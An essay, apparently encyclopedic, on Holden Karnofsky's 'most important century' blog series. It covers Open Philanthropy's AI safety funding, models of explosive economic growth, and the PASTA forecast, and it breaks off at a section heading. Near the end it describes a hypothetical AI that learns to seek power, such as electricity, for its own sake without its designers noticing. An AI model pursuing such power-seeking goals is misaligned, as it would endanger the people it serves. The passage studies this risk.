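# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" Series: A Funder's Public Case for Transformative AI

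## Holden Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy before the series

The "most important century" series is a set of posts that Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropy executive, published on the blog Cold Takes between July and September 2021. Karnofsky argues that the twenty-first century could be the most important in human history, because people may build AI that automates the work behind new science and technology, which could bring a deeply unfamiliar future much sooner than most of us imagine. At the time, Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco and the largest philanthropic funder of work on the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

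Anyone can read the series as an argument and check its steps. In 2021, a researcher hoping for a grant could also read it as an account of what the field's main funder believed. Both readings are fair, and the second depends on how much money was available and how much say Karnofsky had over it.

Karnofsky has spent his career in and around effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Transformative AI means AI that brings humanity into a qualitatively different future, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution or larger. This definition depends on the AI's effects, not on how it works inside or whether it resembles a human mind. Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive, and somebody with "short timelines" expects it soon. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims of its own that conflict with human interests.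 This could happen without malice, for example if a system's training rewarded something slightly different from what its makers wanted.

### From bed nets to AI

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to look for charities with strong evidence of what a donation achieves. It tends to recommend programmes such as bed nets against malaria or deworming pills for children. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's grantmakers, traces Open Philanthropy to a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Alexander Berger (2024) writes that he and Karnofsky were among the founders of GiveWell Labs, a project within GiveWell that looked more widely for good ways to give. The project became an independent organisation in 2017, with Karnofsky as executive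 director.

In June 2021, a month before the series began, Berger became co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky, and they divided the grants. Berger took global health and wellbeing. Karnofsky took longtermism, the term he and Berger use in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* for work to raise the probability of a very long-lasting and positive future. His portfolio included grants on AI risk.

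Karnofsky was once a sceptic. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, then the best-known organisation devoted to AI risk, explaining why he did not recommend giving it money. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, a 2021 interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he sympathises with people who would rather stick to the real world, since he started there himself. He compares his path to that of a jazz listener who begins with Louis Armstrong and ends up loving records that a newcomer hears as noise. He began with people dying of malaria for want of a $5 net. He kept asking whether one could help more people, then whether animals in factory farms should count, then people not yet born, and finally "digital people", conscious persons made of software. Karnofsky thinks each step follows from the last. A reader who stops at one of them can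 still accept much of the series, because caring about digital people affects how large the stakes are but not whether AI might arrive this century and change everything.

### The donors, the grants and the share of the field

Open Philanthropy relied mainly on money from Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Tuna. In 2022 the assets available to it fell by roughly half, and Berger attributes much of the drop to a fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company.

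Staff at Open Philanthropy investigated an organisation and recommended a sum, which the donors then paid, typically through Good Ventures. Good Ventures lists its grants in a public database, and those that Open Philanthropy recommended also appear in a second database. Staff found most candidates through searching and networking. Karnofsky and Berger describe open calls for applications as a new approach.

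Formally, Karnofsky controlled none of the money. Berger says that Open Philanthropy only recommends grants and that Tuna and Moskovitz make the final decisions. In the very early days, getting approval meant emailing Tuna. The donors' involvement rose and fell, and Berger wrote in 2024 that their renewed interest would give them a say in some decisions that staff had recently been making alone. When the series appeared in 2021, before that renewal, a recommendation from Karnofsky's half of the organisation probably had nearly the force of a decision.

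Open Philanthropy's public grants database shows about $336 million for AI safety up to 2023, around 12 per cent of everything the organisation had given. That averages a little under $40 million a year from 2015. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the whole world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Across all its causes, Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million in grants in 2020, according to its *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, and over $400 million in 2021. Global health took a large part of that. The main AI grants that Karnofsky and Berger highlight for 2021 went to two policy research centres (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Centre for the Governance of AI), to the technical lab Redwood Research, and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a study of trends in AI and computing.

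So Open Philanthropy supplied much of the field's budget around 2021, and quite possibly most of it. Its exact share is hard to calculate, partly because the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, received a gift of cryptocurrency that year with a paper value of more than $600 million. If the gift is counted in full, Open Philanthropy's share for 2021 looks small. A commenter on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* suggested the more sensible approach of assuming the institute could turn half the gift into cash and spreading that over ten years, which gives $30 million a year.

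Later years are better documented, though the counts disagree. By the same overview's estimate, Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million in 2024, compared with $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Open Philanthropy's share was nearly four-fifths of the three funders' total. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, gives the funder's own figure for 2024, which is far higher, at $168 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. It lists $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion on the way for 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone came to $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The gap for 2024 may come partly from what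 each count includes and partly from grants missing from public lists. Either way, I'd treat the $336 million above as a minimum.

The funder's share of AI safety funding seems to be falling, though the amount it gives is growing. In the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of roughly $550 million in 2025 (a little over 70 per cent) and $1 billion of about $1.8 billion expected in 2026 (some 56 per cent). These figures are rough, and the bulletin counts some money twice where one fund pays into another. A different comparison suggests a lower share. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a field of $450–750 million. The funder's $168 million would be between a fifth and two-fifths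 of this, though it may leave out policy grants that the larger total includes.

There is no real dispute, even among its opponents, that Open Philanthropy is the largest funder. It calls its giving, together with that of Good Ventures, a "concentrated share" of the philanthropic money, and adds that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. Fortune (2025) reported on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who maps the groups that campaign on AI risk. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a few donors and names Moskovitz's organisation as by far the largest. The money has since become somewhat less dependent on one couple. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports over $1 billion directed across all causes in 2025, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. There was much less of that outside money in 2021.

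### The Worldview Investigations team

Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk since 2015. Around the start of 2019, it began building a team called Worldview Investigations to examine and document the beliefs that guided its choice of causes, especially its beliefs about AI. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, joined that year and eventually led the team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls an early summary of the hypotheses they were investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

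Three reports addressed how soon transformative AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution, a method known as biological anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford that much. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would match the human brain. Tom Davidson asked what odds someone should give human-level AI if they knew little more than how long and how hard people had been trying to build it.

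On "big", David Roodman modelled the growth of the world economy over thousands of years and asked where the trend was heading. Davidson asked whether AI could push growth this century well above anything in the historical record. Carlsmith also covered "bad", in a report that circulated as a draft in 2021. He asked whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity. The team's main report on "fast" came out in 2023, too late for Karnofsky to draw on in the series. In it, Davidson asked how quickly AI would move from partial to full automation of human work.

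According to Carlsmith, the team wanted a thoughtful person who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers to be able to follow its views on AI, and then either agree with them or show where they went wrong. The model was GiveWell's public write-ups on bed nets, which a keen reader can study in depth and anyone else can spot-check. The team did not expect many readers to do this, but hoped that making it possible would keep their own thinking healthier.

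I find that aim admirable, but I think the order of events matters. The grants started four years before the team did, so its members were examining a premise their employer was already spending money on. That doesn't make the reports wrong, but it does mean that people outside the organisation had to read them and do much of the checking.

### Why Karnofsky wrote the series

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says that Open Philanthropy was at first making very large decisions, about people's careers as well as money, on the basis of informal conversations, whiteboard sketches and Google Docs passed between colleagues, so a sceptic had nothing to examine. He says it felt "very unhealthy" to make such a bet that way, and that picking a random person and trying to talk the whole thing through didn't work. Worldview Investigations was meant to fix this. He thought the resulting reports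 were phenomenal, but they were dense and technical, and it wasn't obvious how they fitted together. There was still no single place to send someone who wanted the argument, which he says was driving him crazy.

His second motive was to change how people saw the world. He thought his side was held back largely because so few people shared its view, and that something readable might change that. In Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky says more briefly that he hopes either to win the thesis more attention or to get more chances to be criticised and change his mind. I see no reason to doubt either hope, but they need rather different texts. A plain-language summary of difficult reports will mostly reach people who never open the reports, and those readers are easier to persuade than to recruit as critics.

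Karnofsky thought there was a really good chance of living in the most important century, and his case did not rely on a small probability. In the interview, he says someone might argue that even a 0.1 per cent chance would justify much of what Open Philanthropy was doing, but he isn't sure that's true.

In an acknowledgement on Cold Takes, Karnofsky makes "few-to-no claims to originality". He credits years of discussion in effective altruism and the overlapping rationalist community, whose members are interested in reasoning well. He says much of his thinking comes at least proximately from three people: Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run future; Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment; and Dario Amodei, his brother-in-law and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He calls the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, very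 influential. He attributes the rest largely to the Worldview Investigations reports. His early readers included Berger and Hassenfeld. He also writes that the thesis has a "wacky, sci-fi feel" and is very far from where he expected to end up.

A sceptic's change of mind is some evidence for a view, and Karnofsky's is stronger evidence than most because he spent so much of his career demanding proof from charities. But he changed his mind over years of conversation with people who already held the view, and then with staff whose job was to study it, so his agreement and theirs shouldn't count as independent evidence.

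Karnofsky opened his personal blog, Cold Takes, in July 2021. Its *First Post* (2021) announced a series of about ten pieces on the case that this century has a high probability of being the most important one. It also explained that the blog got its name because he wrote most posts at least a month before publishing them. By the end of September the series had grown to about a dozen main posts plus appendices, with one guest post, by Cotra, on why aligning AI could be difficult. The blog's *About (+highlights)* page says "All opinions are my own," but Karnofsky and Berger listed the series among staff publications in Open Philanthropy's review of its year and described it as incorporating much of the organisation's research.

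## The argument that our era is unusual and growth could accelerate (July to August 2021)

Karnofsky began the series on 13 July 2021, the day his blog Cold Takes opened, and published its first four main posts there over three weeks. In them, he argues that humanity lives at an unusual moment on any long view of history, and that a technology for copying minds could make the economy grow far faster than it ever has. He doesn't try to predict when advanced AI will arrive in these posts, and he leaves the reasons to expect such a technology this century to later ones.

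### The galaxy on one line

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky puts the history of the galaxy on a single timeline. It runs from a lifeless start, through the first life and the first animals able to build computers, to a galaxy full of settlements. He suggests that future spacecraft could mine other planets, build robots and computers there, and found colonies that last for billions of years. At the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, reaching the edge of the Milky Way would take about 1.4 billion years, which he thinks is a massive overestimate. On this timeline, everyone now alive is at the very start of the short period when an almost empty galaxy fills up. Karnofsky admits that this sounds like delusions of grandeur, which was probably the biggest single reason he doubted such arguments for years.

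Karnofsky then considers a "conservative" view, in which humanity reaches the same destination much later, perhaps in 500 years, or in 100,000 if civilisations keep collapsing. On a chart a thousand pixels wide that covers 15 billion years, each pixel stands for 15 million years, so even a delay of 100,000 years would be invisible. People who hold this view must still believe that they live among a tiny fraction of all the people who will ever exist.

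The "skeptical" alternative is that our descendants never fill the galaxy. Space settlement might be impossible, nobody might want it, or humanity might destroy itself first. Aliens might get there before us, or we might be living in a simulation. Extinction caused by misaligned AI gives this view little support, because the AI could spread through the galaxy instead. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 per cent. He objects only to treating them as overwhelmingly likely, since that would require "wild" confidence about the limits of technology, or about what people will choose over thousands of years.

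He also draws on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. He thinks the best analysis suggests that intelligent life is extremely rare. If so, we would already have passed the hardest steps towards settling the galaxy, such as the origin of life or the evolution of brains. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would count heavily against his view, because whatever had stopped it from spreading would probably stop us too.

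The timeline makes it harder to argue that nobody could live at a special time. But 100,000 years is too short to see on the chart, so it cannot show that this particular century is special. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view is less urgent for people alive today, and critics later complained that he had treated it as much the same as his own. He needed a mechanism to argue that the change would come soon rather than eventually.

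### Copying people

Karnofsky takes his mechanism for faster growth from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, in which a boy walks into a cardboard box called the Duplicator and two identical boys walk out. In *The Duplicator*, he asks what such a machine would do to an economy. He assumes that the copies are normal, healthy adults with the original's memories and skills, that their number is unlimited, and that each costs something to make. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could pursue every experiment she now has no time for, and other copies of her could take up physics or computer science.

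The larger effect, beyond relieving busy people, comes from feedback between population and output. In standard economic models, output depends on labour, capital (machines, buildings, energy sources) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital can produce. An extra person adds labour and may also have an idea that raises everyone's productivity. If higher output then supports more people, they can add labour and ideas in turn, raising output further.

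Karnofsky illustrates it with food. Two people live on two units of food, and each has an idea that doubles the supply, which brings it to eight units. That supports eight people, who have eight ideas. Each of these ideas multiplies the food by only 1.5, but together they multiply it by 1.5^8, or about 25.6. The supply grows to about 205 units, enough for 205 people, who have 205 ideas.

Each idea's effect drops from doubling food to multiplying it by 1.5 because good ideas get harder to find. The loop can continue even with a much steeper drop, though it may slow down. If each of the next 205 ideas added just 1 per cent, food would still increase almost eightfold, to roughly 1,580 units, but the previous increase was 25-fold. Growth speeds up only while the number of ideas rises faster than their value falls.

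A footnote gives a version in which growth starts more slowly. A hundred people produce 100 units, every 10 units are enough to make one more copy, and the group's ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent in the first year. In the second year, 110 people produce 115.5 units. Growth builds gradually until the figures are too large for Google Sheets. This happens because output determines the size of the population. When Karnofsky has the population grow at a steady exponential rate instead, the spreadsheet handles about a thousand simulated years without trouble.

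### Digital people

A week later, Karnofsky replaced the cardboard box with digital people, which he considers almost certainly feasible. Each would be a simulation detailed enough to react to a virtual world just as the original person would. The FAQ in Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of the series, starts with the American footballer Jerry Rice as he appeared in a 1997 video game. Rice became more lifelike in later versions of the game, and Karnofsky asks readers to imagine this continuing until the simulated Rice jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes. A digital person could answer email from a virtual office, make video calls, or control a robot body.

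Digital people could do everything the Duplicator's copies could, and they could also run faster than a human brain, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* describes someone making hundreds of temporary copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keeping the most successful. The others could retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to save money. Social science would also change, because researchers could compare people who were identical until the experiment began. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy try it for years and report back.

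Whoever controlled the computers could have almost unlimited power over the people inside them. Digital people need not age or die, so a government of digital people could last as long as its server. A dictator could program the virtual world to reset itself whenever somebody was about to take power away. Karnofsky calls this lock-in, meaning that the rulers or values of a civilisation become fixed for a very long time. The same technique could also protect basic rights permanently. He thinks a digital future could be very good or very bad, and that how people first set it up might decide which.

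A copy that does the work raises output even if it feels nothing. But if the copies have no experiences, a galaxy full of them might have little value in itself, although the humans they displaced would still have serious reasons to worry.

An obvious objection is that software can't do physical work. Karnofsky answers in a footnote that digital people would only have to increase the supply of computers, because more computers mean more digital people. Making computers takes raw materials, research, manufacturing and energy. Digital people could do the research themselves and, in principle, direct robots to do the rest. The argument therefore relies on a footnote to answer a question that economists later spent much of 2025 and 2026 debating, which is whether the physical side of an economy would hold back the rest.

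### The 8,200-year sum

*This Can't Go On*, published on 3 August, turns from imagined machines to ordinary economic growth. Most people are used to an economy that grows by a few per cent a year and expect this growth to continue. Karnofsky calls this outlook "Business As Usual" and argues from arithmetic that such growth can't last forever.

An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years, so after 8,200 years it would be about 3×10^70 times its original size (1.02^8200). To count the atoms in the galaxy, Karnofsky takes a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the sun, and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. This gives about 5.4×10^69 atoms, which he rounds up to 10^70. Even at the speed of light, 8,200 years is too short to leave the galaxy, so each atom within reach would have to support about three economies the size of today's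 world economy.

Energy may run out sooner. Karnofsky cites another calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year and takes up the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

Two days later, Karnofsky wrote *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* to answer readers who wondered why they should care now and felt like saying "call me in a few thousand years". He says he tries to view history as an observer billions of years old would. To such an observer, the current rate of growth has only just started and cannot last long.

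Other readers asked why value should depend on atoms. People already pay for songs and software that use hardly any material, and perhaps they could go on getting more value from the same amount of matter. Karnofsky (2021) replied on 27 August, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, with a deliberately generous example. He supposed that the best second of a person's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, that a "perfect year" consisted entirely of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy became a person having one. He calculated that annual growth of 2 per cent would reach that level in 9,150 years. (He counted ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this only reduces the figure to about 9,000 years.) After another 1,200 years of growth at that rate, each of those people would need a year some 20 billion times better than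 the perfect year.

He doesn't claim to have proved this impossible, but he argues that it would require remaking human experience. He thinks a civilisation able to do that would probably reach the limit of what matter allows quickly, and would have no reason to grow at a steady 2 per cent for ten thousand years.

The reply assumes, as he says openly, that 2 per cent growth means 2 per cent more of whatever is really valuable. Official statistics instead compare each year's goods with those of a year or so earlier, at current prices, so a long chain of small gains in measured output need not add up to a life that anyone would call 10^70 times better. Measured growth might therefore continue past his limit, but it is hard to see how that would preserve the ordinary future that the statistic is supposed to describe.

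Karnofsky sees three main ways steady growth could end. The first is stagnation, in which the economy approaches its maximum size and politics becomes about dividing a fixed amount of wealth. The second is explosion, in which growth speeds up until it hits the limits. The economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20. The third is collapse, in which a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, misaligned AI or some other disaster permanently ends growth at today's rate.

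Karnofsky infers that this will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, because only about 82 more could match it. It could also be the fastest, or the last. The calculation falls far short of showing that this century is the most important, because a growth rate that has to end within 8,000 years could fade so gradually that no generation noticed. He doubts that stagnation is the most likely outcome, mainly because growth has sped up over the past few thousand years.

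### Why the economy could reach infinity on paper

For that claim he relied on a colleague. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, David Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out the random shocks that Roodman added, the idea fits in one equation:

dY/dt = aY^(1+e)

Y is the size of the economy, dY/dt is how fast it increases, and a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^e. If e is zero, the growth rate stays at a and the economy grows exponentially, as in Business As Usual. If e is negative, the growth rate falls as the economy gets larger. If e is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

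When e is positive, the equation has the solution

Y(t) = (Y₀^(−e) − a·e·t)^(−1/e)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start. The expression in brackets shrinks as time passes and reaches zero when t = 1/(e·g), where g is the growth rate at the start. At that moment Y is infinite. The case e = 1 shows why without any calculus. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes 35 years, the next ones take 17.5, 8.75 and so on. However many you add up, the total never passes 70 years, and infinitely many doublings fit inside it.

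Roodman argues that e would be above zero because one person can use an idea without taking it away from anyone else. If you double the world's workers, machines and skills, you can run a second copy of every factory, and output doubles. If you also double the stock of technology, every factory becomes twice as productive, and output quadruples. In his worked example, output starts at 1 and rises to 4 in a generation. The larger economy can then invest four times as much in each input, including research, and output multiplies by 9 to reach 36. One more round at the same rate of investment would multiply it by 49.

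Roodman's model, fitted to the historical estimates, projects that economic output will become infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years. Nobody expects that to happen, but Karnofsky reads the result as a forecast of the fastest growth possible before the economy hits physical limits. Roodman is more cautious and takes it as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable. When he added natural resources that production could use up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed.

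An earlier forecast of this kind is a discouraging precedent. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly announced that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date passed a few weeks ago. Population growth had peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### How birth rates broke the loop

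Von Foerster's curve failed because people started having fewer children, and the loop in the Duplicator post broke for the same reason. For most of history, more food meant more surviving children. From about 1880, in the richer countries, higher output led to richer people with smaller families, a change economists call the demographic transition. New ideas still raised output, but the extra output no longer increased the number of people who could come up with more ideas.

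Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy uses the transition to reconcile two patterns that seem to conflict. Growth in world output has sped up over ten thousand years, yet since 1900 income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a fairly steady 2 per cent a year. In the equation, e was above zero while more output led to more people, and since then the economy has behaved as if e were about zero. The number of researchers has grown, but ideas have become harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancel out. As population growth slows this century, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too. If nothing else changes, Davidson expects economic growth to decline, so the same theory also supports a forecast of stagnation.

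AI could close the loop again. If machines can do any job a person can, and do it more cheaply, firms can expand the labour supply by buying more AI workers. Higher output then pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas, which raise output further. Karnofsky's later posts use the name PASTA for AI that could play this role in science and technology. It wouldn't have to resemble a digital person, because the loop needs only something that produces ideas and that money can buy more of.

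Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and puts the chance of it by 2100 at over 10 per cent. To get this figure, he multiplies a chance of at least 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of at least a third that explosive growth follows. His best guess is higher, at about 30 per cent. In his opening post, Karnofsky says he will argue that there is "a good chance" of a productivity explosion by 2100. The two views are compatible if 30 per cent counts as a good chance, but a casual reader of the blog would probably expect a higher figure.

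Mainstream economists expected much slower growth. In the survey that Davidson found most useful, every expert was at least 90 per cent sure that growth in income per person would average below 5 per cent a year to 2100. The survey did not ask about explosive growth or advanced AI, so the answers reflect the experts' default assumptions more than a considered rejection of those possibilities.

### Weak evidence about the distant past

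For most of the period before 1800, Roodman's figures for the size of the world economy are little more than population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. His total for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people times $400 each. The population estimates are also partly guesswork. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who examined the evidence at length, doubted that it showed a smooth acceleration. History might instead consist of separate phases, each with its own typical rate of growth.

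The model also fits the best-recorded centuries rather badly. When Roodman gave it only the data up to 1700, actual world output in 1820 was higher than 95 per cent of its projections. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also far above the model's projections, and those since 1990 were below. The industrial revolution looks more like a break with the past than random variation around a smooth curve. Davidson points out that models of this kind tend to put today's growth at around 7 per cent, about twice the actual figure. In the formula above, halving g doubles the wait. When he anchors a similar model to actual growth, the explosion comes about 40 years later.

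Karnofsky replies in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that he thinks the data fit an accelerating pattern reasonably well, though he is far from confident of it. If they turned out not to, he would rely instead on the shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, since growth became much faster after each. In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that another such shift would produce an economy that doubles every two weeks or less. Karnofsky concludes that without a smooth pattern of acceleration, his arguments would be "some amount weaker" but most of his conclusions would still hold.

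This is a fair point, but Hanson's extrapolation rests on a couple of past transitions, and Karnofsky himself says there is no strong reason to expect the next to follow the pattern. Better support for the loop comes from a test that doesn't need world totals. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance one time in 120. The sample is tiny and the regions differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if more people have more ideas.

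The history of growth matters less than its prominence in the series suggests. It mainly shows that growth has accelerated before and could do so again. Whether AI would cause the next acceleration depends on how an economy with AI would work, and most of the debate has since been about that question.

### Bottlenecks

Economists have long objected that an economy can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. Davidson considered this objection in 2021. Regulation, mining, physical experiments and the time people need to adjust could all slow growth, and a single essential task that only humans can do might prevent explosive growth. He replied that people would have enormous incentives to remove such obstacles, that some large economies have already grown by 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer ones, and that one willing country might be enough. He gave less than even odds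 that bottlenecks would keep growth below 30 per cent, but admitted that he had spent very little time on the question. In a later appendix, Karnofsky named full automation as a weak point in the series.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has since developed the objection furthest. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) relays his favourite illustration. An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

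Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Production consists of many tasks, all of them essential. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and they set it below one, which means that tasks are poor substitutes. Suppose it is a half and all tasks matter equally. If machines did 90 per cent of the tasks at infinite speed, and no workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise tenfold. At 99 per cent it would rise a hundredfold. These gains are huge but finite, and automating the last few tasks would add more output than automating all the earlier ones.

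Jones and Tonetti find that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They also find that growth will accelerate, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, the growth rate reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes in their model become infinite around 2060.

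They call the second case extreme and present its date as remarkably late, but it is early for Karnofsky's argument, which requires an explosion only some time before 2100. The results also depend on a bold approach to measurement, in which they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. They warn that the numbers may change, as some already have. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier draft in which output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

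Davidson returned to the question with three co-authors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They study several areas of research that speed one another up, while rising output funds more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and just 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this, provided automation spreads fast enough.

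Despite their different headline conclusions, both camps expect growth to accelerate as machines take over tasks, and both allow for an explosion if automation goes far and fast enough. They disagree about how fast automation will go. Jones and Tonetti estimate its speed from several decades of American business data, using only the computer industry in their second case, while Davidson and colleagues estimate it from recent progress in AI. Neither set of data includes an AI that can do nearly everything, so a reader's view of the economics will depend on what they already believe about the technology.

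The effect on growth also depends on what AI automates. In a review for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This is awkward for Karnofsky, whose argument relies on AI that automates science. In his note on historical growth, he says he thinks fully automating research would be enough even without fully automating production, citing Davidson's report. The disagreement is hard to settle without knowing how quickly automated scientists would find ways to automate production.

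Some economists have narrowed the question to AI research, where the first loop would probably appear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes close to restating the Duplicator. Making AI cheaper to run increases the number of automated researchers, so it has the same role as population growth in ordinary models. Progress cannot keep accelerating if AI gets cleverer but no cheaper, because the number of researchers stays fixed. But if AI only gets cheaper, humans must still do the remaining work, and they set the pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds possible shortages of data and of computing power for experiments as further limits.

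The optimistic case has also become more specific. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about 18 months, if returns to research hold up and no other bottleneck appears. As of September 2026, the gains from automation had not reached the level needed to trigger this acceleration, though newer systems were probably getting close. The evidence on whether computing power would limit the acceleration was mixed.

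Even a runaway loop in software would have to affect the physical world before it could produce 30 per cent growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical tasks could preserve a need for human labour however much computing power there is. But the model assumes that some essential physical tasks resist automation and, in the case of unlimited computing power, that at least one would be infinitely costly to automate, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In his footnote about robots that mine metal and build computers, Karnofsky makes the opposite assumption with about as much evidence.

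Published growth forecasts still vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out scenarios that range from an extra 0.12 per cent of growth a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 per cent or more, from an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone, so on his view growth figures would give no warning.

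Jones sees a milder form of the same problem in his own theory. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that slow links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. An AI that was superhuman only at writing software might do little for growth but still enable someone to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

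## The forecast of transformative AI and the odds attached to it (August to September 2021)

From 10 August 2021, Karnofsky turned to when AI might be able to automate research and so speed up growth. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He based the figures on technical reports, many of them by his own staff, which he summarised in weekly posts.

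### An AI that does science

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky introduces the term PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for the technology whose arrival he is trying to forecast. PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or several working together.

Most people discussing the subject talked about human-level AI or "artificial general intelligence", roughly a machine that can do whatever a person can. Karnofsky wanted to avoid the baggage of that debate, and he thought something narrower would be enough. A machine that designs experiments and finds cheaper ways to copy itself would restart the loop between ideas and output even if it lacked other human abilities. The narrower definition also lets him avoid arguing about whether machines really think. PASTA is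 still a demanding target because "all the human work" includes the work done in laboratories and factories.

To show how somebody might build it, Karnofsky compares two chess programs. Deep Blue followed rules people had written, such as awarding nine points for capturing a queen. AlphaZero began with random moves, played against itself, and adjusted the connections in an artificial neural network after each game. In principle, one could train an AI scientist the same way, with a panel of human judges scoring how much each "move" advanced science. Karnofsky calls this wildly impractical. He thinks it more likely that different systems would learn different jobs, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors or originality, and "manager" systems handing out the work. Companies would build these for commercial reasons, until eventually the systems together could do everything a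 human researcher used to do.

Training of this kind rewards results without specifying how the system should get them. Suppose a system is rewarded for advancing technology and usually earns that reward after gaining control of more electricity. It might end up pursuing electricity for its own sake, and its designers might not notice until it was very powerful. The forecast therefore covers misaligned AI as well as a scientific boom.

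### From the size of a brain to a date

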